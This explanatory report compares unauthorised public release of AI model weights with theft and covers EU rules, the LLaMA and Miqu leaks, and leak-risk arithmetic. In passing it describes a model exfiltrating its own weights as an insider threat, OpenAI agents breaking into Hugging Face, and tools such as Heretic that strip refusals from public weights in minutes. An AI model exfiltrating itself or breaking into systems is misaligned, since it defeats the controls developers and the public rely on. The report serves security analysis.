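# Unauthorised public release of AI model weights: how it differs from theft and how developers prevent it

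## What model weights are and what counts as an unauthorised release

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. They are stored in ordinary computer files, which people can copy like any others. An unauthorised release happens when weights become public without the approval of those entitled to give it. It may be deliberate, as when a customer's employee posts the files online, or accidental, as when an engineer uploads the wrong folder. Theft happens when an unauthorised party takes a copy of the weights, which it may never share. The two can coincide, and some controls work against both, but they have different causes, so a developer that has prepared only for theft has left several other ways for a release to happen.

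### Weights, checkpoints and access

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers call the layout of these operations the architecture. The weights are the values that the operations multiply by and add. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them a little at a time until the model's output is good. The research organisation RAND (2024), in its study of how to protect the weights of the most advanced ("frontier") models, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters that a model learns in training, as does this section. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and RAND estimated that frontier models already needed terabytes of storage in 2024.

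Developers save the weights repeatedly during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. An early checkpoint can continue a text but hasn't yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests, as later ones have. Some developers also keep a "helpful-only" version, without the usual refusals, so that evaluators can measure the model's full capabilities. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for advanced models, uses the word "model" to cover many versions, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A developer therefore has many versions to protect, and the one that gets out may not be the one its customers know.

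Most people never handle these files. They use hosted access, which means they send a request to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models to itself. It detected uses that could have supported biological weapons development, banned the accounts and reported them. The developer of an open-weight model deliberately makes the weights available for public download, so users can run the model on their own machines and the developer may never learn what they do with it. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all offer some open-weight models.

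A copy of the weights works without the developer's consent because nothing in the arithmetic depends on the developer. A program loads the file, performs the multiplications and produces text. If that program contains a licence check, the holder can use a different one. Encryption prevents use only as long as the holder lacks the key. RAND listed just two things that a holder needs besides the weights. One is computing power, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. The other is the architecture, which a capable holder might work out from the structure of the weights. RAND cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output at its price for running a model. These figures are old, and a terabyte-sized model still needs a rack of specialised chips, but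 the holder avoids the large one-off cost of training and pays only the much smaller cost of running the model.

A model's safeguards offer little protection once someone else holds its weights. Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not come with the weights. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a holder can undo it with further training. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, made both points to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, and concluded that almost nothing stops a holder from abusing a model. The same problem arises with weights that a developer releases on purpose. In a joint paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally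 enforceable" once others hold the weights. They add that a system's risk depends on the model, its use and the new holder's safeguards, as well as on openness.

### Release and theft as two separate questions

People often use "leak" for any escape of weights, but these cases differ in who moved the weights and by what right, and in whether the weights ended up with a private holder or with the public. The table gives one example of each combination.

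| Who moved the weights, and by what right | Weights end with a private holder | Weights end with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Someone entitled to approve the move | A developer gives a customer a copy under contract: authorised sharing | A developer publishes an open-weight model: authorised release |
| Someone with legitimate access but no right to pass the weights on | A researcher at the developer takes a copy to a rival: theft | A customer's employee uploads the customer's copy: unauthorised release |
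| Someone with no right of access | A state's hackers copy the weights and keep them: theft | An intruder copies the weights and then posts them: theft and unauthorised release |

The bottom right-hand cell covers cases that are both theft and unauthorised release. An intruder who steals weights and then posts them has done both, possibly months apart. A stolen copy can be made public at any time, and this cannot be undone, which is why RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is publicly available.

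The middle row needs more explanation. A customer's employee who publicly uploads the customer's copy has released the weights without stealing them from the developer, because the developer knowingly gave the customer the files. A researcher inside the developer who copies weights out of its storage and posts them has committed both theft and unauthorised release, because permission to work with the weights doesn't include permission to remove them. A developer that sends the files to the wrong customer by mistake has lost control of a copy, but neither theft nor release has occurred if the customer deletes it. Otherwise, the outcome depends on what the customer does with the files.

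When he was interviewed in August 2024, Nevo knew of two leaks of capable models: LLaMA, from Meta, and Miqu, from the French company Mistral. In each case, someone who already had access had put the weights online. Nevo judged both leaks to be outside the main concern of his RAND study, which was confined to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. The interviewer contrasted them with the case of a well-resourced attacker who takes weights that everyone at the company wants to protect. Nevo accepted the contrast except for the word "everyone", because no company can be sure that all of its employees want the weights protected. This matters because insiders may either steal weights or release them publicly, and the developer may be unable to tell which has happened until the files turn up somewhere.

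### How European texts draw the distinction

The EU's AI Act distinguishes unauthorised release from theft. Recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, concerns the cybersecurity of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Recital 115* says providers should consider "accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures", and then defence against cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. At least the first two, accidental leakage and unauthorised release, can happen without an attacker.

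The recital does not define its terms, and they do not exactly match those in the table. It separates accidental leakage from unauthorised release, which suggests that the legislators had deliberate acts in mind for the latter. In this report, an accident that makes weights public counts as an unauthorised release, but one that delivers them to a single stranger does not.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared to help companies meet the Act's requirements, gives more detail. It was published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The security commitment lists unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft together. Accidental leakage appears instead in the glossary, in a slightly surprising place.

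*Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition (Zacherl, 2025), reproduces the full entry for "insider threats". The entry first covers hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems that have access to an organisation's sensitive resources. Its examples include senior management, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get themselves hired, and a model that exfiltrates itself, meaning that it moves its own weights out of secure storage. The entry ends with "and/or accidental model leakage", so it groups hostile acts with accidents. There is a practical reason to group them, because a careless employee and a malicious one hold the same permissions, and a rule that stops a single person from sending weights outside will stop either of them.

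A model can be counted as an insider for a similar reason. If it runs inside the developer's network with access to tools and files, it does not have to break in. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can offer to AI security, argues that conventional cyber security is necessary against outside attackers but cannot be the answer to AI insiders.

The glossary also defines "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as access to weights, or their transfer, "from their secure storage by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". Because access is enough, the definition would cover an intruder who opened the files but copied nothing. It also applies equally to secret theft and public dumping, because it doesn't depend on where the weights end up.

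Read literally, the entry also leaves out some releases. An engineer who is authorised to handle a set of weights and publishes them by mistake is hardly an "unauthorised actor", and a customer that posts its own copy may never have accessed the developer's secure storage. However, the same chapter elsewhere gives "model leakage/theft" as examples of exfiltration, which suggests a broader meaning. The glossary has no entry for "unauthorised release" that could settle the question. The answer matters to a company that publishes weights by accident, because the Code sets a deadline for reporting exfiltration.

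### Who can authorise a release

The definition of an unauthorised release depends on the phrase "those entitled to give it", and entitlement can come from several places.

In the simplest case, authority to release a model's weights comes from the company's own rules. The Code does not name an officer who must sign. Signatories decide whether to put a model on the market by applying their own risk criteria, and a risk report on a model counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's governance procedures require. One company may leave the decision to its chief executive, while another may also require a committee's agreement. Senior management is the first example in the Code's list of possible insider threats, and an executive who orders an upload in defiance of the company's procedure has not authorised it in any useful sense, however senior they are.

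Approval also applies to a particular set of weights and a particular time. A company that approves the publication of one checkpoint has not approved the publication of another in the same folder, which may lack refusal training. According to Nevo, Meta had been planning to release LLaMA's weights anyway, but not at the time they leaked. A plan to publish later does not authorise publication now, and a developer's good-natured reaction to a leak does not authorise it retroactively.

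The company's consent is sometimes not enough to authorise a release. If two organisations train a model together and agree that neither can publish it alone, an upload by one partner is unauthorised even if its board approved it. A company that builds on weights licensed from someone else may own its improvements but still need the licensor's permission to distribute the result, because anyone who downloads the improved model also gets much of the original. What a co-owner or licensor can veto depends on the contract, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a release was authorised.

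The law can limit the company's power to release weights in two ways. If a statute or court order forbids publication, or requires an official's consent, the company cannot authorise the release on its own. If the law only attaches duties to publication, such as filing a report beforehand, and the company ignores them, the release is unlawful but still authorised, because the decision to publish was the company's to make. This distinction will not be sharp in every legal system, but it prevents every regulatory breach from counting as an unauthorised release.

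The term should also exclude releases that the developer chose to make, even if others consider them reckless. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, CBS News reports. They conceded that such models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that open weights also help defenders find and repair vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days that, where safeguards are concerned, he thought the opposite at least as likely. Critics can cite work by Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, which got Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to produce recipes for chemical weapons. But Moonshot itself chose to make the weights public, so whether it should have done so is a question about policy, and better security would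 not have prevented the release.

A release can also be unauthorised without doing much harm. The LLaMA leak was unauthorised, but Nevo thought it was not a major event from a security standpoint. Whether a release is authorised matters because the remedies differ. Multi-party authorisation, a rule that at least two people must approve a sensitive action, can stop an employee who acts alone, but not a management that has decided to publish. Laws, public criticism and pressure from investors may sway management, but are unlikely to deter someone who uploads a file anonymously.

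Weights reach the public without approval by three main routes, and the developer's last chance to stop the release comes at a different point in each. In the first, a recipient passes on a copy that the developer knowingly supplied. The files are already outside the developer's systems, so the developer depends on contracts, the recipient's security and having chosen its recipients well. In the second, someone copies weights out of the developer's systems and the copy ends up online. The copying may be done by an employee, an intruder or conceivably the model itself, and the developer can still catch the transfer while it is under way. In the third, staff upload the wrong files to the developer's own publishing channel or publish a model there before it has the required approvals. Nobody breaks in and the upload can look like ordinary work, so alarms built to detect theft may not go off.

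## Why publication and theft do different harm

Theft usually gives a model to one new holder, who has reasons to hide it, while publication gives it to anyone who can download and run it. The developer also soon hears about a public release. Most other differences in harm follow from these facts.

### Who gains the model and who finds out

A thief who keeps stolen weights private adds only one holder, probably a skilled and well-funded one, because breaking into a leading developer is hard. Publication also gives the weights to companies, universities, criminal groups and small states that could never have stolen them. Most individuals cannot afford the hardware for a very large model, but an organisation can rent it. Publication may change little for the most capable states, which might be able to steal the weights anyway. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*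 quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who said that preventing states from stealing American weights would take "extreme" measures that are incompatible in the near term with developing AI quickly. If he is right, publication makes the most difference to people who could not have stolen the model.

A developer may never learn of a theft, because the original files stay in place and outsiders can't see a copy that the thief runs on private servers. A public upload is much easier to notice. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that it also lets the developer check whether the model is its own. The developer can train a model in advance to react to a secret phrase, then type that phrase into a suspect copy.

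This knowledge is useful to others besides the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders with access to them can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Publishing a closed model's weights ends that preparation time for everyone at once, but defenders know it has ended. After a secret theft, defenders still have time to prepare against most attackers but, without knowing it, have none against the thief.

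Publication is harder to reverse than theft, though neither is easy. In principle, a government could seize a thief's servers or bargain for the return of a stolen copy, though this is hard to imagine if the thief is a major power. After publication, there is nobody to bargain with. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on how to release advanced models openly, says that open weights have "no undo button". Takedown requests can make the files harder to find but cannot remove copies from private machines.

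A published model also takes less work to misuse than a stolen one. A thief has to remove the model's refusal training with whatever expertise they have. After publication, one competent person can remove it and post the altered model for everyone else to download.

### Why thieves hide weights and leakers publish them

Banerjee's essay, which he says he wrote hastily, considers the incentives for stealing weights but doesn't study known thefts. A thief could strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. A thief could also sell it to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million, although Banerjee doubts that a stolen model would hold its value when open models are only months behind. He sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because a lagging country could use it to catch up. He doesn't expect a thief to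 make money by selling public access, since the original developer has more chips and could charge less.

Nearly all of these uses work better in secret. Banerjee notes that a state exposed as the thief would face diplomatic consequences, and that the developer would tighten its security, which might prevent a second theft. Publication would also give the model to the thief's rivals. A state might still publish to damage the developer or its home country, but it would lose most of what made the weights worth stealing.

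People who publish weights for ideological reasons want them to be widely available. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a tool that removes safeguards from open-weight models, explained his views to NPR in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Heretic works on weights that are already public, and nothing in the interview suggests that Weidmann has leaked any. But an employee with the same views and access to closed weights would have a reason to post them, and would gain nothing by keeping them secret.

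Banerjee thinks activists are very unlikely to steal frontier weights in order to publish them, because they would first have to break in. This argument applies only to outsiders, since insiders and recipients already have access. A developer that ranks threats by hacking skill will therefore put states at the top and may overlook a junior engineer at a customer's office, who needs no hacking skill to publish the weights.

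### How quickly safeguards come off public weights

In May 2026 the Financial Times used Heretic, which is freely available on the code-sharing site GitHub, to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware (report published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. In tests by the newspaper and Alice, an AI security company, altered models also gave responses on biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

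Weidmann told the newspaper that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 altered models, that these had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own claims, and one person or automated program can download a model many times, so the download figure is not a count of users. The ten-minute test is better evidence of how quickly safeguards can be removed, because the newspaper ran it.

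Listings on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, also suggest rapid growth. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that the site listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, which have been altered by one common method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. By autumn, a search for the word returned more than 8,000, according to CBS News. The listings can include several versions of one model, so the count is a better measure of how common the practice has become than of how dangerous it is.

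Some open-weight models need little alteration to comply with harmful requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused only 26.9% of hazardous biology prompts, while the top closed models refused over 90%, Transformer reported. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in AISI's hacking tests, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times.

These cases all involve models that developers chose to publish, and a leaked model could be easier or harder to alter. An unusual architecture might delay people for a while, since existing tools may not support it. But a developer that plans an open release can test how the model behaves without its refusals and leave dangerous material out of the training data. Google told the Financial Times that it evaluates its open models before launch and that removal of safeguards is a known problem for all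 of them. A company that expects to keep a model on its own servers has less reason to prepare for this, since it relies partly on filters that don't apply to a downloaded copy. If the leaked checkpoint is a helpful-only version, it has few refusals to remove. It seems prudent to assume that refusal training will protect leaked weights for days at most.

### A rough estimate of the added exposure

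The harm from a leak depends partly on what people could have downloaded anyway. A simple way to estimate the difference between publication and theft is to multiply, for each, the number of actors who gain the model by the number of months until an equally capable open-weight model appears. Misuse may continue after that date, but the leaked copy then gives its holders little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

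Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported on 29 May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, AISI put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four to seven months for hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the ranges it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under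 seven months older. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In its tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

Suppose that a thousand organisations (an invented number, for easy arithmetic) have suitable hardware and want an unrestricted copy of the latest closed model, and that one of them is a state able to steal it. If the model leaks on the day it launches, the added exposure is 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 holder-months at the short end of the range and 1,000 × 7 = 7,000 at the long end. A later leak adds fewer months per holder, and a leak before launch adds more.

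| What happens | Extra holders | Months before an open equivalent | Added exposure in holder-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state steals the model at launch and keeps it secret | 1 | 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 |
| Someone publishes the model at launch | 1,000 | 4 to 7 | 4,000 to 7,000 |
| Someone publishes it three months after launch | 1,000 | 1 to 4 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Someone publishes it two months before launch | 1,000 | 6 to 9 | 6,000 to 9,000 |
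| The state steals it at launch and its copy becomes public two months later | 1 for two months, then 1,000 | 4 to 7 | 2,002 to 5,002 |

A model needs the most protection before its developer launches it, and may need much less once it is several months old. A developer that discovers a theft should still try to prevent publication because, as the last row shows, nearly all of the exposure in that case comes after the copy becomes public.

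Holder-months measure access, not harm. A thousand holders might include 990 curious companies and ten criminal groups, while a single state might use the model to plan attacks on hospitals and power stations. Comparing harms would require weighting each holder by the harm it is likely to do, and nobody has good figures for that.

### Where the estimate fails

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, and at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. SecureBio put Kimi K3 about 8.1 months behind the closed frontier in biology. With a thousand holders, a lag of 8.1 months would mean 8,100 holder-months, about twice the result from Epoch's general average. Someone assessing a leak should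 use the lag for the model's most dangerous capability, which may be much longer than the average.

Even within one field, an overall score can mislead. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's engine for running web code. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. An open model with a similar average score can't replace the leaked one for an attacker who needs one of the hardest skills.

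Average lags are also least reliable for models that are unusually far ahead, which are the ones a developer most wants to protect. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open models stay six or seven months behind the trend, they would take 13 or 14 months to match it, two or three times the lag in the table. This is an extrapolation, but AISI also warned that its July result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

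The calculation fails more completely if open developers withhold a capability. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it said the model's ability to exploit software flaws had "developed faster than we expected" and that it would release the weights two weeks later. The White House reportedly plans to bring open-weight models into its AI framework once they reach the hacking ability of Mythos. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company does not publish models it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently mitigate that risk. If every capable developer followed such a policy, no open equivalent would arrive, and the months in the calculation would have no upper limit.

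A leak can also shorten the lag, because other developers could train on the leaked model's answers and produce open models of similar ability sooner. The formula would then give a shorter period of exposure even though the leak had made the situation worse. The lag should therefore come from a forecast that assumes no leak.

### Whether publication is the worse outcome

Publication gives the weights to everyone, including the state that would have stolen them, so it cannot be better than theft in terms of who gets access. It could be preferable only because defenders benefit from having the weights too, or because the state loses the advantage of exclusive access.

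The best source for the defenders' side is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from companies defending open weights. It followed the launch of Kimi K3 and talk in Washington of action against Chinese models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatory companies on 24 July, the day the letter came out, and PPC Land gives 77 in its account of Amodei's reply three days later. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 by 2 August.

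The signatories admit that once weights are out they are "beyond the original developer's control", and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argue that open weights help defenders simulate attacks and respond to them, as well as find flaws. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure.

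At least one real case supports the signatories. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The signatories were defending deliberate releases, but their reasoning could extend to stolen weights. If a hostile state already has a model in secret, publishing the weights would at least let the state's targets study the model too.

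Theft can also do more harm than publication because it can stay secret. An undetected thief may return to steal later models, while a public leak gives the developer a reason to find and fix the security flaw. A thief who is the only outsider with an advanced model can also use it against people who don't know what to prepare for.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He agreed with the signatories about competition, cost and customers' control. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as his main example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, but defending a population takes years even in the best case. He wants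 all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release so that such questions are settled for each model.

Amodei's main worry is that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than the United States, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether they publish their models. His second worry is misuse by other people. A secret theft would add to the first danger, while an unauthorised release would add to both, because it would give the model to those governments and to many other actors. Amodei was not writing about leaks, but on his premises publication looks at least as bad as theft.

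Others argue more generally that attackers benefit more than defenders. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that attackers generally have the advantage, and that even if a model helped to design a vaccine after a deliberate outbreak, the vaccine would come too late for many people. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave an example from software, showing that GLM-5.3 could take public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already repaired the flaws, but users remained at risk until they received the update. This is one program and one kind of attack, but the delay between writing a fix and installing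 it is common in software.

Whether publication or theft does more harm depends on the model. If its most dangerous ability is in biology, publication is very probably worse, because it gives the model to more people, including some who want to cause mass casualties, and defenders can do little with a copy of the weights. If its most dangerous ability is in hacking, the comparison is closer because defenders can make some use of the model too, although a sudden release doesn't give them the time they need. Secret theft may be worse when the thief's advantage depends on nobody else having the model, as with an unreleased system that speeds up a rival's research. If a model has no dangerous abilities, the harm from either is mainly commercial.

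### What the case for openness implies about leaks

Someone can support open-weight models and still oppose every unauthorised release. The July letter does not ask developers to publish all their models, as the Center for AI Safety points out, and its signatories speak of "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". Most of the benefits they list also depend on permission. A start-up has a licence to build its product on a model released with permission, and a hospital can adapt one without wondering who owns it. Neither could safely rely on leaked files. Some of the security benefits carry over, because researchers and defenders might learn from studying a leaked model, but legal risk would deter many of the institutions best placed to study it.

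An approved release also lets the developer choose the checkpoint, test it, publish instructions and warn defenders beforehand. A leak takes away those choices, and the leaker may post a version that was trained on confidential company documents and repeats their contents. Approved releases that caused no disaster are therefore weak evidence that a leak would be harmless, particularly since the models developers keep closed tend to be more capable.

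The case for openness implies that some leaks matter less than others. If an equally capable model is already available for download, a leak adds little danger to the public, however much it harms the developer. The EU's Code of Practice similarly exempts models from its security commitment if they are less capable than an open model. The comparison should cover dangerous abilities as well as overall scores, because open models lag behind closed ones by different amounts on each.

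Özcan and her co-authors propose a tiered approach between general openness and general secrecy. Developers would decide how openly to release a model based on a rigorous risk assessment and evidence that they can mitigate the risks, and would restrict or withhold the model when there is a credible threat of misuse. Özcan and her co-authors acknowledge that there are no common standards for such decisions, so one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous. They were writing about approved releases, but their proposal works only if developers can keep withheld models from getting out. Otherwise, one person with access to the files could publish a model that had failed the assessment.

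## Leaks by outsiders who were given a copy

A developer can withhold a model from the public and still give copies to selected outsiders. Researchers may need the weights to study how the model works, and a customer with confidential data may want to run the model on its own machines. Anyone with access to these copies can post them online. The two best-documented leaks of this kind date from 2023 and 2024. Both models are now obsolete, but a current model could leak the same way, because neither leak depended on a technical weakness that has since been fixed.

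### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and described it as a way of "further democratizing access" to AI research. The four LLaMA models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and in tests they roughly matched much larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence for non-commercial research. The researchers downloaded the files to their own machines, where Meta could not see or control what they did with the files.

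On Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and it spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. People shared the files as torrents, where everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Somebody filed a request on Meta's GitHub page asking the company to add a torrent link. At two bytes per weight, the largest of the four models takes up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

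Meta's spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the company's strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also sent takedown requests. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to ask Meta how it had assessed the risks before sharing the model. Despite the leak, Meta let the public download the model's successor, Llama 2, in July.

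Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up in "the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. A university that respected the licence still had to apply for access, while a spammer could use the torrent. But the harm seems to have been modest. CyberScoop wrote that the model could easily produce spam and disinformation, but that adapting it to more harmful tasks would take a fair amount of skill. Nevo later judged the leak a minor event for security.

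### Miqu

Mistral had given a few early customers copies of a model that it built quickly by retraining Llama 2. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a version of it on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, linked to the files on 4chan the same day. The Hugging Face listing specified the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and people guessed that "Miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized".

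Quantising a model means storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Seventy billion weights need 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, but only 35 at half a byte. Quantising reduces quality somewhat, but in most early tests by users the leaked model still equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked the model deliberately for publicity, since it had published Mixtral through a torrent.

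Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the model. He described it as an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", and told readers to "stay tuned" for better ones. On the Hugging Face page, he joked that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not ask them to remove the files. The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral planned to have the files taken down.

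Mensch also said the leaked copy was watermarked, which can help a developer recognise its own model, but he didn't say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. The customer's contract is not public, so it is unclear what the employee had agreed to or what penalty followed. The phrase "quite openly" suggests that Mistral had not guarded the files closely.

Quantisation did little to limit what people could do with the model. Another user soon posted a version converted back to a more convenient format, though the conversion could not restore the precision lost in quantisation. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist quoted by VentureBeat, expected people to train improved models from this version.

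Both developers had little reason to worry about these leaks. Meta was moving towards open release anyway, and the leaked Mistral model was an old one that showed off the company's abilities. Their reactions are therefore weak evidence of how the developer of a leading closed model would respond.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

If a developer gives copies to *n* recipients, and each leaks the model with probability *p*, independently of the others, then they all keep it private with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. One leak is enough to make the model public, because anyone can then copy the files.

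| Number of recipients | Each leaks with probability 0.1% | Each leaks with probability 1% | Each leaks with probability 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 33.1% | 87.1% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% | over 99.9% |

These probabilities are invented. Nobody can estimate the real ones from two famous leaks, particularly without knowing how many other recipients kept their copies private. But the table shows that the more recipients there are, the more trustworthy each must be. For the total risk to stay below 5% with 200 recipients, each would need to have less than about a 1 in 3,900 chance of leaking.

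When the total risk is small, it is roughly *n*, the number of recipients, times *p*, the probability that each one leaks. Halving the number of recipients therefore reduces the risk about as much as halving each one's probability of leaking. When there are already many recipients, removing one barely reduces the risk. If each leaks with probability 1%, the first recipient adds one percentage point to the total risk, while the two-hundredth adds only 0.14 points, because a leak is already likely without it. A developer therefore reduces the risk most by being selective at the start.

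The risk also grows the longer recipients keep their copies. If each of 40 recipients has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 33% over one year and 70% over three. Deleting copies when a project ends reduces the risk. A leak in the later years may matter less, though, if open models have caught up by then.

The risk of a leak may also be better estimated by counting people than organisations. Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people across those companies probably had access, and thought that unauthorised access was bound to happen. The companies were using the model rather than holding its weights, but the same arithmetic applies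 to weights. If 40 recipients each let 50 employees handle the file, and each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%.

Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak the weights, and one careless recipient can account for most of the total risk. If 39 recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking them and a fortieth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 13.4%. If the fortieth were as careful as the rest, it would be 3.9%.

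The most doubtful assumption is that recipients leak independently. They may use the same software, so one flaw could expose several of them, and the same developer has vetted them all, perhaps badly. Shared causes make leaks cluster, which lowers the chance of at least one leak for a given average *p*. Suppose the developer's vetting is equally likely to be good or bad, and each recipient's chance of leaking is 0.1% if it is good and 1.9% if it is bad. The average is 1%, but with 40 recipients the chance of at least one leak is about 29%, rather than the 33% it would be if recipients leaked independently.

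That is little comfort, because *p* may rise with *n*. An employee who knows that 200 organisations hold identical files may expect to get away with posting them. A developer may also check its two-hundredth recipient less carefully than its first. Developers can use the formula to compare plans, but not to work out how much risk they are taking.

### Choosing recipients and limiting what they get

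Vetting lets a developer turn away recipients with poor security or an obvious reason to leak. It is less reliable for predicting what each employee of an approved organisation will do. Mistral had selected its early customers, and an employee of one of them still leaked the model. A developer can reduce the number of people able to leak the files by asking recipients to name those who will handle them and to keep that list short.

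Licences and contracts can require recipients to store the files securely, log access, delete the files by a fixed date and promptly report any loss. They work best against a company that has money and a reputation to lose and that the developer could identify as the source of a leak. They do little to deter an anonymous employee who doesn't expect to be caught, and people who download the leaked files never signed the contract. A contract that requires secure storage may prevent more leaks than one that only provides for damages afterwards.

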